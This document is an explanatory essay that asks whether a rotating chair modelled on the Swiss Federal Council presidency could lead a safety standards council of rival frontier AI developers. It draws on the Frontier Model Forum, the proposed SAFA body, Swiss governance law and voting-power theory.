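# Could a Swiss-style rotating chair lead a safety council of rival AI developers?

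## What would the council be, and why consider a rotating chair?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, known as frontier developers or labs, compete for the same customers and researchers, and when one releases a strong new model, the others come under pressure to release their own. Several lab leaders now want common safety rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote in a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the race between companies and countries was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported the call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic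 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The council would write common rules for the developers, and it would need a chair to call its meetings, set its agenda and speak for it. Rivals find it hard to agree on who that should be. According to Fortune (2026), Musk co-founded OpenAI and later X.ai partly because he worried that Google would control extremely powerful AI. Given that history, he will not readily accept a Google executive as permanent chair of a council that can delay X.ai's models, and Google has no more reason to accept Musk.

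Switzerland's national government has no permanent head. Its Federal Council consists of seven ministers of equal rank, who come from competing parties and each run a department. The Swiss parliament, the Federal Assembly, elects the seven and makes a different one president each year. The president chairs the meetings, speaks for the government and can take provisional measures when a matter cannot wait, but keeps running the same department and cannot give the other six orders.

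Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a safety council of rival AI developers with a chair that rotates like the Swiss presidency, so we have to put a design together first and then judge it by its parts.

### The seven-developer council

The hypothetical council works as follows.

- Seven frontier developers hold one seat each. Every seat carries one vote, whatever the company's size or the strength of its models.
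- The council decides by simple majority. When all seven vote, four votes are enough.
- The chair passes to another developer every year, in an order that the members fix at the start, so that each developer chairs one year in seven.
- The chair prepares the agenda, runs the meetings and represents the council to governments and the public.
- In an emergency the chair may order a provisional measure, which stands only until the full council can vote on it.
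- Nobody has a veto. Neither the chair nor any other member can stop a decision that the majority supports.

Suppose five members want every new model tested before release for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, and two members object. The rule passes and applies to the objectors too. If one of them is chairing that year, it still has to present the rule to the outside world as the council's own.

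The design differs from the Swiss one in at least one important way, which is that the developers have no body above them like the Swiss parliament, which elects the ministers and chooses the president each year. Each representative would answer to a company, and a fixed rotation would determine the chair instead of a yearly election. The number seven comes from the Swiss council, but it is close to the number of AI firms that already sit together on one board, which is six.

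### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

That board belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In May 2024 the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. A hired executive director, Chris Meserole, leads the Forum, which says an operating board of members' representatives oversees its work. Member firms fund the Forum through fees.

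The firms have equal seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, republished by the data site Siviq, describes one class of voting member, each of which appoints one director. The return also lists five voting board members at a time when four firms had a director on the board, which suggests that Meserole had a vote too. By the time of the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, six firms each had one person on the board. Most of these directors worked in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. None was a chief executive. People in such posts can agree on a good practice, but a council that might tell a company to delay a model would need members who can commit the company to the delay.

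The Forum has equal seats, like the Swiss arrangement, but no binding vote. Its mandates are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and help firms and governments share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. The closest thing to a mutual obligation is an agreement on sharing information, which the member firms signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in models, such as tricks that get round their safeguards; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, which would not pay for much large-scale testing of its own.

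A seven-developer council could grow out of the Forum with little change in membership. Firms can ignore a Forum brief they dislike, but council members would agree beforehand to comply with the council's votes, even when they lose four to three.

The Forum's experience also shows how hard it is to define a frontier developer. For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Applicants must also show that they have the expertise and resources to build or deploy such models at scale, a track record on safety, and an intention to contribute. The threshold for a frontier model changes whenever someone releases a better one. A council with seven fixed seats would need a rule for what happens when an eighth company overtakes one of the seven, and the members writing that rule would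 have an interest in it.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The more ambitious plan began with Hassabis's essay of 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to establish a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it to set and enforce rules for its own members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

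The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored high enough would become a "Frontier Lab", wherever it came from. At first, the labs would voluntarily hand over new models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for cyberattack and biology capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money.

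In the interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. In the seven-developer council, by contrast, every vote belongs to a developer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. Even there, they see a risk that the public members' own conflicts of interest will shift the board away from public priorities over time. A council with no public members would start with less protection against that shift.

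Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed the proposal, and Fortune reported that both Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Two days after the essay came out, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis roughly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, and that some body should set standards, certify compliance and be able to limit access to systems that are too dangerous. They agreed less on who should have the authority. Amodei had asked for a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. A rotating chair is one answer to a small part of the question of who would be in charge.

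In July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan, with the involvement of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but this federal version then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry first. Both accounts summarise the same report by the technology news site The Information, and they are compatible, since opposition from two such companies could easily have reduced support for the order within the government. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported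 that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. Meta therefore worked against a stronger body even though it had a seat at the Forum.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a safety standards body even before Amodei's public call in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

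SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for outside auditors. It would also turn labs' existing safety promises, which each lab worded differently, into practices that an auditor can check. 李 gives the fullest account of the open questions. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some of that testing now, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to do all of it. The group also had not decided how companies would become members. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open-source models (models that anyone can download and run), but the standards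 could apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold.

Enforcement is the largest gap. The standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan notes that nobody had said what SAFA could do to a company that broke them. Nobody had publicly described its voting rules either. The planners were looking for well-known outsiders to serve as chief executive and chair, so the chair may not rotate among the members the way it would under the Swiss model.

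As of early December 2026, SAFA does not seem to have launched. Meanwhile, the government has become involved again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. It also reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If SAFA does open in early 2027, companies will already have hired the auditors whose qualifications it is supposed to define.

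### The case for passing the chair around

A permanent chair of a body like SAFA would be commercially valuable to the company that held it. Ministers would call its chair first, and journalists would treat the company as the responsible one. Hassabis told Axios that merely having one's model tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", and chairing the body would bring more prestige than that. With yearly rotation, no company could keep that prestige, because each of the seven would chair for one year in seven and spend the other six as an ordinary member under a rival.

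Rotation also lets a company join without accepting a junior place. Three firms are building SAFA, and any developer that joins later will enter a body that its competitors designed. The Straits Times quoted Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who had accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. With a fixed order, the smallest and latest of the seven would know on the day it signed in which year it would preside over Google and OpenAI. The founders could offer this without giving up money or votes.

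A rotating chair also lowers the stakes of each appointment. Members have reason to fight over the choice of a permanent head, because a bad one may last for many years. With a fixed order there is no contest to win, and an unsuitable chair is gone in twelve months. Members can tolerate a chair they distrust if that rival has one vote in seven, cannot block anything and will soon step down. This argument depends on the office being weak. The more a chair can do alone, especially in an emergency, the more it matters who holds the office that year, and the less the one-year limit reassures the other members.

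The last argument for rotation is that it gives every developer experience as chair. After seven years, each would have drafted an agenda that six competitors had to accept, looked for the fourth vote needed for a majority, and publicly defended a decision it had opposed in private. A company that has done this may be more patient with the next chair, if only because it knows its own turn will come again. This is plausible, but it is the weakest argument for rotation because it relies on a guess about how companies learn.

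Seven years is a long time in this industry, however. If the council began in 2027, the last developer in the queue would first take the chair in 2033. The Forum is only three years old, its definition of a frontier model looks back only twelve months, and Hassabis thinks AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human is probably a few years away. A promise of the chair in 2033 is worth little to a company that may have fallen behind by then, or that expects the important decisions to come before 2030. If members shortened the term to six months, everybody would have a turn within three and a half years, but each chair would have less time to learn the job, and foreign governments would have a new person to deal with twice a year.

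Rotation also does nothing for those outside the seven, since a company without a seat never gets a turn. Gomez's complaint about the rules was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are ...". Nguyen and colleagues argue that industry can pay for and staff most of what a frontier standards body needs, but cannot "supply its own neutral convener". A rotating chair would never be neutral, because it would always be one of the competitors. The hope is that members will accept seven biased chairs in succession more readily than a single permanent one, since none has long enough to bend the rules in its own favour. How far a chair could bend them in a year depends on the powers of the office.

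## What may the Swiss president do, and what not?

Three layers of law govern the Swiss presidency. The Federal Constitution, printed in English in the Swiss Parliament's *Manual* (2024), covers the office in a few lines. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997), or GAOA, sets the voting rules and lists the president's tasks. Ordinances that the Federal Council wrote for itself add details, such as who rules on a president's conflict of interest.

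### Election and rotation

Article 174 of the Constitution makes the Federal Council the country's highest executive authority. Parliament elects the council's seven members to four-year terms after each general election, and must give the country's regions and languages appropriate representation (Article 175). Article 176 limits the president's term to one year and bars the outgoing president from serving as president or vice-president the following year. Under Article 177 the seven decide as a "collegial body", so each decision belongs to all of them, and each member prepares and carries out the business of one department.

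None of these articles sets an order of rotation. The only limit is on consecutive years, so parliament could lawfully alternate between two favourites for decades. According to Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland has no head of state*, parliament mainly chose influential ministers between 1848 and 1890, and Karl Schenk and Emil Welti each held the office for six years, though never two in a row. The chair has passed from member to member in order of length of service only since the 1890s, and this is still an unwritten rule.

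By custom the vice-president becomes president the following year, and Swissinfo describes this as automatic, but parliament still votes every December. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, became president for 2026 with 203 of 210 valid votes, as Lettau reported in *News* (2026). He had last been president in 2021. The gap was five years rather than seven because ministers leave and their successors join the end of the queue. The Swiss Federal Council says Parmelin will leave the government on 31 December 2026, which will change the order again. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, is next in line for the presidency.

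The seven-developer council's fixed order gives every member a firmer claim to the chair than a Swiss minister has, but it also removes a safeguard. The Swiss parliament can pass over a minister after a scandal, whereas a developer whose model had caused serious harm in November would still take the chair in January. Members could add a yearly vote to confirm the next chair, but that would again give them something to fight over.

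### How the seven decide

Under Article 12 of the GAOA, ministers decide together and then represent the decisions of the whole council. They must take major decisions "jointly and at the same time" (Article 13), and a simpler procedure applies to the rest. The council can form committees, normally of three members, but a committee may only prepare decisions (Article 23). A similar rule would stop the three largest labs from settling matters among themselves and presenting the other four with the result.

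The president cannot block discussion of a subject by not calling a meeting, because any member may ask for one at any time (Article 16). The council needs at least four members present to decide anything, and a decision needs a majority with at least three votes in favour. The president also votes, and that vote counts double in a tie, except in elections (Article 19). In practice the ministers look for consensus and rarely vote, according to the Swiss Federal Council. Once they have decided, each minister has to defend the result in public, even if it conflicts with their own convictions or their party's line.

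Article 12a is less well known but probably matters more for a safety council. It requires ministers to inform the Federal Council regularly about their business, particularly its risks and possible difficulties, and allows the Federal Council to request specific information from any of them. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to tell six competitors about risks and difficulties with its own models without being asked. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is narrower.

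Swiss ministers can presumably speak frankly because the law protects what they tell each other. The public has no access to their discussions (Article 21). The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Aide-mémoire* (2014), an official guide for ministers, warns that passing papers from the council's internal consultations to a political party is in many cases a breach of official secrecy, which carries up to three years in prison. Developers would have to rely on contracts instead, and even a scrupulous representative would find it hard to forget what a competitor had revealed about an unreleased model.

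### When a member must leave the room

A minister with an immediate personal interest in a matter must withdraw from it under Article 20 of the GAOA. The Swiss Federal Chancellery says this applies when the matter affects the minister considerably more than it affects other people, for instance because of personal or economic ties. Defending the interests of a party or region does not count as a personal interest.

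The president rules on whether a minister has to withdraw from a decision, and the vice-president rules when the president's own withdrawal is in question. If the minister disputes the ruling, the other ministers decide in that minister's absence, under Article 4 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordonnance sur l’organisation du Conseil fédéral* (2013). Ministers who withdraw take no part in preparing the decision and leave before the discussion begins. Another member of the council, acting as deputy, usually takes over the file.

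The rule can be narrow because Swiss ministers give up most commercial ties when they take office. They may not do other paid work or act as director or manager of a business. Representatives on the seven-developer council would work for the companies whose products they judged. An OpenAI executive who owns OpenAI shares has an economic interest in a vote on whether Google may release a model, and a more direct one in a vote on OpenAI's own. The Swiss test, applied literally, could require every member to withdraw. If members could instead defend their company's interests as a minister may defend a party's, nobody would ever have to withdraw.

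A workable rule would lie in between, such as excluding only the developer whose model or accident is under discussion. That would leave six voters, so votes could tie.

### Are there really no extra powers?

Article 25 of the GAOA gives the Swiss president several powers over what reaches the council and when. The president has no greater say over the final decision, except for a casting vote in ties. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Everything you need to know about the Swiss presidency* (About Switzerland, 2026) describes the president as leading the government "without having any specific additional powers", and Swissinfo calls the casting vote the office's only prerogative. Both descriptions are right about the final decision but too strong overall, because they leave out the Article 25 powers.

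The president prepares the agenda and the discussions, and tries to reconcile members who disagree. Under Article 2 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Government and Administration Organisation Ordinance* (1998), the president also sets the most important items and themes for the next three or six months, after consulting the departments. The president may instruct a colleague to bring an item to the council at a given time, and may order an investigation into a matter at any time. When departments cannot agree on which of them is responsible, the president decides (Article 47). The power to call for an item, and a duty to coordinate important business that involves several departments, took effect only in January 2014, according to the amendment notes on droit-bilingue.ch, a site that publishes Swiss laws in several languages.

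The power to call for an item is probably the most worth copying. A minister with an awkward reform might prefer to leave it for next year's president, and a developer would have similar reasons to avoid raising its own problems. With this power, the chair could require Meta to present its safety tests for a new model before release. The chair could not dictate what Meta proposed or how the other members voted on it.

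The power to investigate would be harder to transfer. A Swiss president who orders an inquiry can only suggest measures to the council. The departments also all belong to one administration, which answers to the whole council. If a chair from Anthropic ordered an inquiry into an accident at X.ai, the chair's staff could learn how a competitor builds its models. Someone outside the companies would have to carry out the inquiry and report only what the members needed for a decision.

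The president also has no general authority over the other departments. Each minister normally has the unrestricted right to give instructions in his or her own department (Article 38), and the council as a whole decides who gets which department (Article 35). Unlike prime ministers in many countries, the Swiss president cannot dismiss ministers or move them to other posts. The council can give the president an important matter from a colleague's department, but it must set out who is responsible for what, and the mandate may not outlast the president's year in office.

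Emergencies are the main exception. Under Article 26, the president can order precautionary measures, or decide for the council when it cannot meet, but must submit such decisions to the council for approval afterwards.

### Speaking for the council

Switzerland's head of state is the whole seven-member Federal Council, not the president, according to the council's *Role of the President of the Swiss Confederation*. All seven members therefore receive a foreign head of state on a state visit. When the Swiss president travels abroad, the Swiss call it a "presidential visit", even if the host country treats it as a state visit with full honours. The seven almost never go abroad together, although they did in 1906 for the opening of the Simplon tunnel.

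Under Article 28 of the GAOA, the president represents the council at home and abroad. The president gives speeches on New Year's Day and the national holiday, holds a reception for foreign ambassadors and travels a good deal. But the whole council approves the president's speeches on state visits beforehand, according to Swissinfo, and it can send another member in the president's place. The council also appoints a separate spokesperson from its permanent staff to inform the public on its behalf (Article 10a), so the president is not its usual source of news.

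The president also cannot commit the Swiss Federal Council by signing alone. The president and the head of the council's permanent staff must both sign documents in its name, unless the staff use an official electronic seal.

These small rules affect how much the chair is worth commercially to the company that holds it. If the members approved the text of important speeches and employed their own spokesperson, that company would have less room to present its views as the council's. Both measures would take little effort. But nobody could police the chair's private conversations with ministers.

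### The staff who stay

The chair changes every January, but the Federal Chancellery always runs the meetings. Parliament elects its head, the Federal Chancellor, for four years. The current Chancellor is Viktor Rossi. Articles 30 to 33a make the Chancellor the council's chief of staff. The Chancellor advises the president, draws up work plans, keeps the minutes, checks whether the departments are carrying out the council's decisions, and can request information from them. The Chancellor may speak at meetings and make proposals on the Chancellery's own business, but has no vote.

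The council needs such an office because of its workload. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Council Affairs Section*, ministers deal with around 2,500 items a year in roughly 100 hours of meetings, or less than two and a half minutes per item. Officials must have settled most of them in advance. A president with a department to run and only twelve months in office could not organise this alone.

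The Chancellery also gives the president some extra help, but too little to make the presidency a rival centre of government. A career diplomat on loan from the foreign ministry plans the president's trips abroad, and a writer helps with speeches and articles. The president also has a fund of 5,000 francs for charities and people in need.

A developer council without a permanent office would depend on the staff of whichever company was chairing. Its files would move from one competitor to the next every year, and each outgoing chair would know more about current business than its successor. The Frontier Model Forum already has the beginnings of such an office, since it employs an executive director. Permanent staff would gain some influence, because only they would remember why the council had made a decision five years earlier. The Swiss accept such influence and give the Chancellor no vote.

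### One proposal from draft to public defence

Suppose that in 2026 the economics department wants to tighten a rule on exports. The responsible office drafts a proposal and asks other interested offices to comment by a deadline. Officials try to resolve their differences at this stage. Parmelin, as economics minister, then signs the proposal, which opens what Article 15 calls the joint reporting procedure. The Chancellery sends the proposal to the other six departments, which can object in writing, and the economics department replies. Any remaining disputes go on a list of differences.

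The Chancellery draws up the agenda four days before the meeting, which usually starts at nine on a Wednesday morning. The day before the meeting, the president goes through the list of differences with the Chancellor and the two vice-chancellors. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council meeting*, uncontested proposals go on an orange list, which ministers usually approve quickly. Politically important proposals go on a white list, and ministers discuss them one by one, sometimes over several meetings.

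If the export rule is on the white list, the president speaks first, followed by the head of the department that proposed it, the vice-president, and then the others by seniority, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Parmelin is both president and head of that department, so he promotes the proposal and chairs the debate about it. The recusal rule does not prevent this, because running a department does not in itself create a personal interest. The council's rules provide for handing such a matter to another minister, or the chair to the vice-president, only in an extraordinary situation. A developer council would need to make the handover automatic, because the chair's own products would often be on the agenda.

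Suppose the ministers vote four to three for a stricter rule than Parmelin wanted. A vice-chancellor completes the minutes, and the spokesperson checks that the press release matches the decision. After that, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, "only one voice will be heard". If Parmelin's department prepared the rule and it goes to parliament, he would normally have to present it there and defend the version he voted against. On the developer council, a company that had argued for light testing and lost might likewise have to send its own executive to explain to a government why heavy testing was right.

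Here are the president's main powers and their limits under the Swiss rules.

| Matter | May do alone | May do subject to the council's approval | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Prepare it; set priorities after consulting departments; require a colleague to bring an item by a set date | | Take away a colleague's right to submit proposals or ask for a meeting |
| Votes | Vote, and break a tie | Settle formal matters that the council has delegated | Block or overturn a majority decision |
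| Departments | Run his or her own; decide which one is responsible when they disagree | Take over a colleague's important business for a limited time | Give orders in a colleague's department; hand out departments |
| Investigations | Order one at any time | Have the measures he or she suggests put into effect | Impose measures because of the findings |
| Recusal | Rule that a colleague must withdraw, if the colleague does not dispute it | | Rule on his or her own withdrawal |
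| Representation | Represent the council at home and abroad | Give speeches on state visits | Act as sole head of state |
| Emergencies | | Order precautionary measures, or decide when the council cannot meet, with approval afterwards | Withhold such a decision from the council |
| Term of office | | | Serve two years in a row, or be vice-president the year after |

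## How much power does a chair have when nobody holds a veto?

If no member can stop a decision alone, the chair's influence depends on the voting rules, especially how many votes a decision needs, what happens in a tie, and who chooses the options and the order in which members vote on them.

### How many votes should a decision need?

A council can require more than a simple majority without giving any member a veto. With seven members, three can block a decision that needs five votes, and two can block one that needs six. Only unanimity lets one member block a decision alone.

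The voting threshold strongly affects how often the council can act. Suppose each member has a 0.8 probability of voting yes on a typical proposal, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the proposal passes with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.210. For the other rules, we add the probabilities of every number of yes votes that meets the threshold.

| Votes needed | Members needed to block | Chance that the proposal passes | Chance that a given member votes no and loses |
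|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.967 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.852 | 0.131 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.577 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.210 | 0 |

If seven members each supported 80 per cent of proposals and voted independently, they would pass nearly all proposals by simple majority but only about one in five by unanimity. Real votes would not be independent, because the developers read the same research and face the same governments. The threshold matters less as their votes become more alike. If all seven always voted the same way, 80 per cent of proposals would pass under every rule.

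The last column of the table shows that each member loses more often under an easier rule. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the choice of a voting rule as a balance between two costs. External costs are the losses a member expects from other people's decisions. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of agreements that never happen. They rise as more members have to agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule for a member is the one with the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational member would always want unanimity if there were no decision-making costs.

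According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the rise is steep because every partner is replaceable under a simple majority but not when everyone must agree. Suppose a developer offers to vote for a rule in return for an exemption for its own products. If the council needs four votes, the other supporters can look for an uncommitted member who asks for less. If it needs all seven, they must grant the exemption or give up the rule, and every other member can make a similar demand.

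A simple majority is easy to defend for a council of seven, although Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about it. Raising the threshold from four votes to five changes the result only when exactly four members vote yes. The higher threshold then spares three members a rule they oppose and denies four members a rule they want. If the stakes are similar for everyone, the change is worthwhile only when an unwanted rule hurts a member more than 4/3 times as much as missing a wanted one. Going from five votes to six requires a ratio of more than 5/2, and going from six to unanimity requires a ratio of more than 6. These ratios do not depend on how likely members are to vote yes.

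For a general rule, such as how to report accidents, the two losses are probably about equal, and four votes seem enough. But a company ordered to delay its model could lose much more than the other members would lose without the order. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand something close to unanimity when a collective decision could take away their property or rights. Their example is towns where a landowner may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change a plot's permitted use. They also think it is rational to use different rules for different kinds of decision. The council could do the same by requiring four votes for general rules and five for orders against a single company, and still give nobody a veto.

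The theory assumes that members don't know which side they will be on in future votes. It doesn't hold when members can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. Developers can predict some of their disagreements. For example, a company that lets anyone download its models may expect to lose votes about open models for years, and would then want a higher voting threshold from the start.

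### How a veto can return

Lasting coalitions can also bring back the veto. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A council that decides by simple majority is a single veto player, and none of its members is one individually unless the same majority forms every time. If four developers agree to vote only with each other, each of them can stop any decision by withholding its vote, and the other three have no influence. The council then has four veto players, although its rules give nobody a veto. The three companies planning SAFA would need only one regular ally to form such a bloc.

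Tsebelis uses the European Union to illustrate how much vetoes slow a group down. For years, its member governments decided by unanimity even where the treaties allowed majority votes. The Single European Act, which Tsebelis says they signed in 1987, introduced voting by qualified majority (a threshold above one half). The governments then took up hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The new voting rule probably wasn't the only cause, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes must already have wanted more common laws.

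Absences can create vetoes too, if the rules require a fixed number of yes votes. Suppose the council always needs four. When six members vote, four is two thirds of them, and when five vote, it is four fifths. When only four vote, all of them must agree, so each has a veto. Tsebelis describes this effect in the European Parliament, where some decisions need a majority of all members, present or not. If a third of the members are absent, three quarters of the rest have to vote yes.

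The council can avoid this by counting only the votes cast, but then a very small group could decide for everyone. The Swiss rule requiring at least three votes in favour guards against both dangers. When four ministers vote, three can carry a decision against the fourth.

### What a casting vote adds

So far the chair has been just another voter. A casting vote changes that, and we can measure by how much with the Banzhaf index, which is the share of the other members' possible votes in which one member's vote decides the result. For member *i* of a council with *n* members, the formula is:

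Banzhaf index of *i* = (combinations of the others' votes in which *i* decides) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of voting power in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965, according to Napel's *Voting Power* (2017). Napel shows why counting votes alone can mislead. If three shareholders hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of a company and decide by simple majority, any two of them can win. All three therefore have the same power, although the largest holds more than three times as many shares as the smallest.

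When all seven developers vote yes or no, a tie is impossible, so the casting vote has no effect. For any one member, the other six can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. That member's vote decides the result when exactly three of the six vote yes, which happens in 20 of the 64 cases. Every member, including the chair, therefore has a voting power of 20/64, or 0.3125.

If one developer drops out, the chair faces five others, who can vote in 32 ways. When two of them vote yes, the chair can vote yes to make it three against three, then carry the proposal with the casting vote. When three vote yes, the chair can vote no to create a tie, then defeat the proposal with the casting vote. Each of these splits can occur in ten ways, so the chair decides the outcome in 20 of 32 cases and scores 0.625.

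An ordinary member's vote decides the outcome much less often. If the chair votes yes, the member's vote matters only when exactly one of the remaining four also votes yes. If the chair votes no, it matters only when exactly three of the four vote yes. Each situation can arise in four ways, so the member is decisive in 8 cases out of 32, a score of 0.25. With one voter missing, the chair's score has doubled, and the chair is now 2.5 times as powerful as any other member.

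For comparison, a member with a veto in the full council of seven would score 42/64, or 0.656. A chair's vote among six voters therefore decides the result almost as often as a veto holder's would among seven. But a veto holder can block something that everyone else wants, while the chair needs at least two allies to win. *The flip side of power* (Bolle and Otto, 2022) notes that, under random voting, a chair who breaks ties is generally decisive more often than ordinary members, and that veto holders are more powerful still.

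The index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this assumption on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* and rejected it. Their data come from electorates far larger than a council, but the objection applies here too. If the developers nearly always agreed, the casting vote would hardly matter, and if they split into two lasting camps of three, the chair would decide every time. The chair's relative advantage depends less on the assumption than the scores themselves do. If each member votes yes with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the chair's vote decides in about 26 per cent of cases and another member's in about 10 per cent, so the ratio is still 2.5.

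### Why recusal gives the chair more power

When all seven members vote on an ordinary rule, they cannot tie, so the chair's casting vote has no effect. It matters most when the council judges a single company. If a developer withdraws while the council discusses an accident with its own model, the remaining six can tie, and the chair who breaks the tie would usually be one of that developer's competitors. If the accident happened at the chair's own company, the deputy, also a competitor, would preside and hold the casting vote.

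Rotation gives each developer an equal turn with this power, but serious accidents happen at irregular intervals. One developer might chair through a quiet year, while another might decide the future of a rival's most important product. A company with some choice over when to report a problem would also have a reason to wait for a friendlier chair.

Abstentions have the same effect as recusals. If one of seven members abstains, the other six can split three to three, so a member that wanted to avoid a difficult vote could leave the decision to the chair. When only four members vote, the Swiss rules prevent the president from passing a tied motion. The English translation of the Swiss Federal Assembly's Act says that a valid decision "requires the votes of at least three members", which could mean only that three must take part, but the German text makes it clear that three must vote for the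 decision. The president's double vote still comes from one member, so a president can pass a motion tied three to three but not one tied two to two.

The council does not have to give its chair a casting vote. Under rules published by the legal database AustLII, the presiding member of one Australian committee has only an ordinary vote. A tie leaves the question unresolved, and the presiding member can schedule another vote. Britain's *Chiropractors Act 1994* gives the chair of a committee a casting vote but, for some decisions, requires the chair to use it in favour of the chiropractor concerned.

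Either approach would make the six voting developers equal again. Each would score 10/32, or 0.3125, as in the full council, whether ties always failed or always passed. The members would only have to decide beforehand whether a tie should favour the company or caution. If ties failed, a proposal whose supporters each vote yes with a probability of 0.8 would pass 90 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent when the chair breaks ties. That is a small reduction in return for not letting one competitor decide ties.

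### When a casting vote hurts the chair

A casting vote can even work against the person who holds it. Suppose one developer has withdrawn after an accident, and the other six are choosing whether to suspend the model until an outside audit is complete, restrict it to approved customers, or publish a warning and leave it on sale. The six fall into three pairs, and each pair votes together.

| Pair | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
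|---|---|---|---|
| The chair and an ally | Suspend | Restrict | Warn |
| Moderates | Restrict | Warn | Suspend |
| Sceptics | Warn | Suspend | Restrict |

The sceptics dislike restriction most because they think a system of approved customers would burden every developer for years, while a suspension would end.

All six vote at once, and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes for their first choice, each option gets two votes, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of suspending the model. But the moderates can predict this, and suspension is their last choice. If they vote for a warning instead, it beats suspension by four votes to two. A warning is the sceptics' first choice, the moderates' second and the chair's last.

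The chair would like to promise the moderates that it will vote for restriction, so that they can do the same. But its casting vote makes this promise hard to believe. Once the moderates had voted for restriction and the sceptics for a warning, the chair could vote for suspension, creating a three-way tie, and then break the tie in its own favour.

In 1969 the voting theorist Robin Farquharson showed that a chair with a casting vote may do worse than one with only an ordinary vote, a result known as the chair's paradox (Brams, Felsenthal and Maoz). The paradox depends on strong assumptions about what the members know and how they reason. *The Trembling Chairman Paradox* (Alós-Ferrer, 2022) finds that the chair's favourite can also be a stable result if players allow for one another's small mistakes, although a stricter version of that test brings the paradox back. *The Bayesian chair voting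 game* (Granic) finds that the chair may again get its favourite when the others do not know the chair's preferences. In two laboratory experiments with three-person committees, reported in *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018), the chair's favourite won 56 and 48 per cent of the votes, against a prediction of zero.

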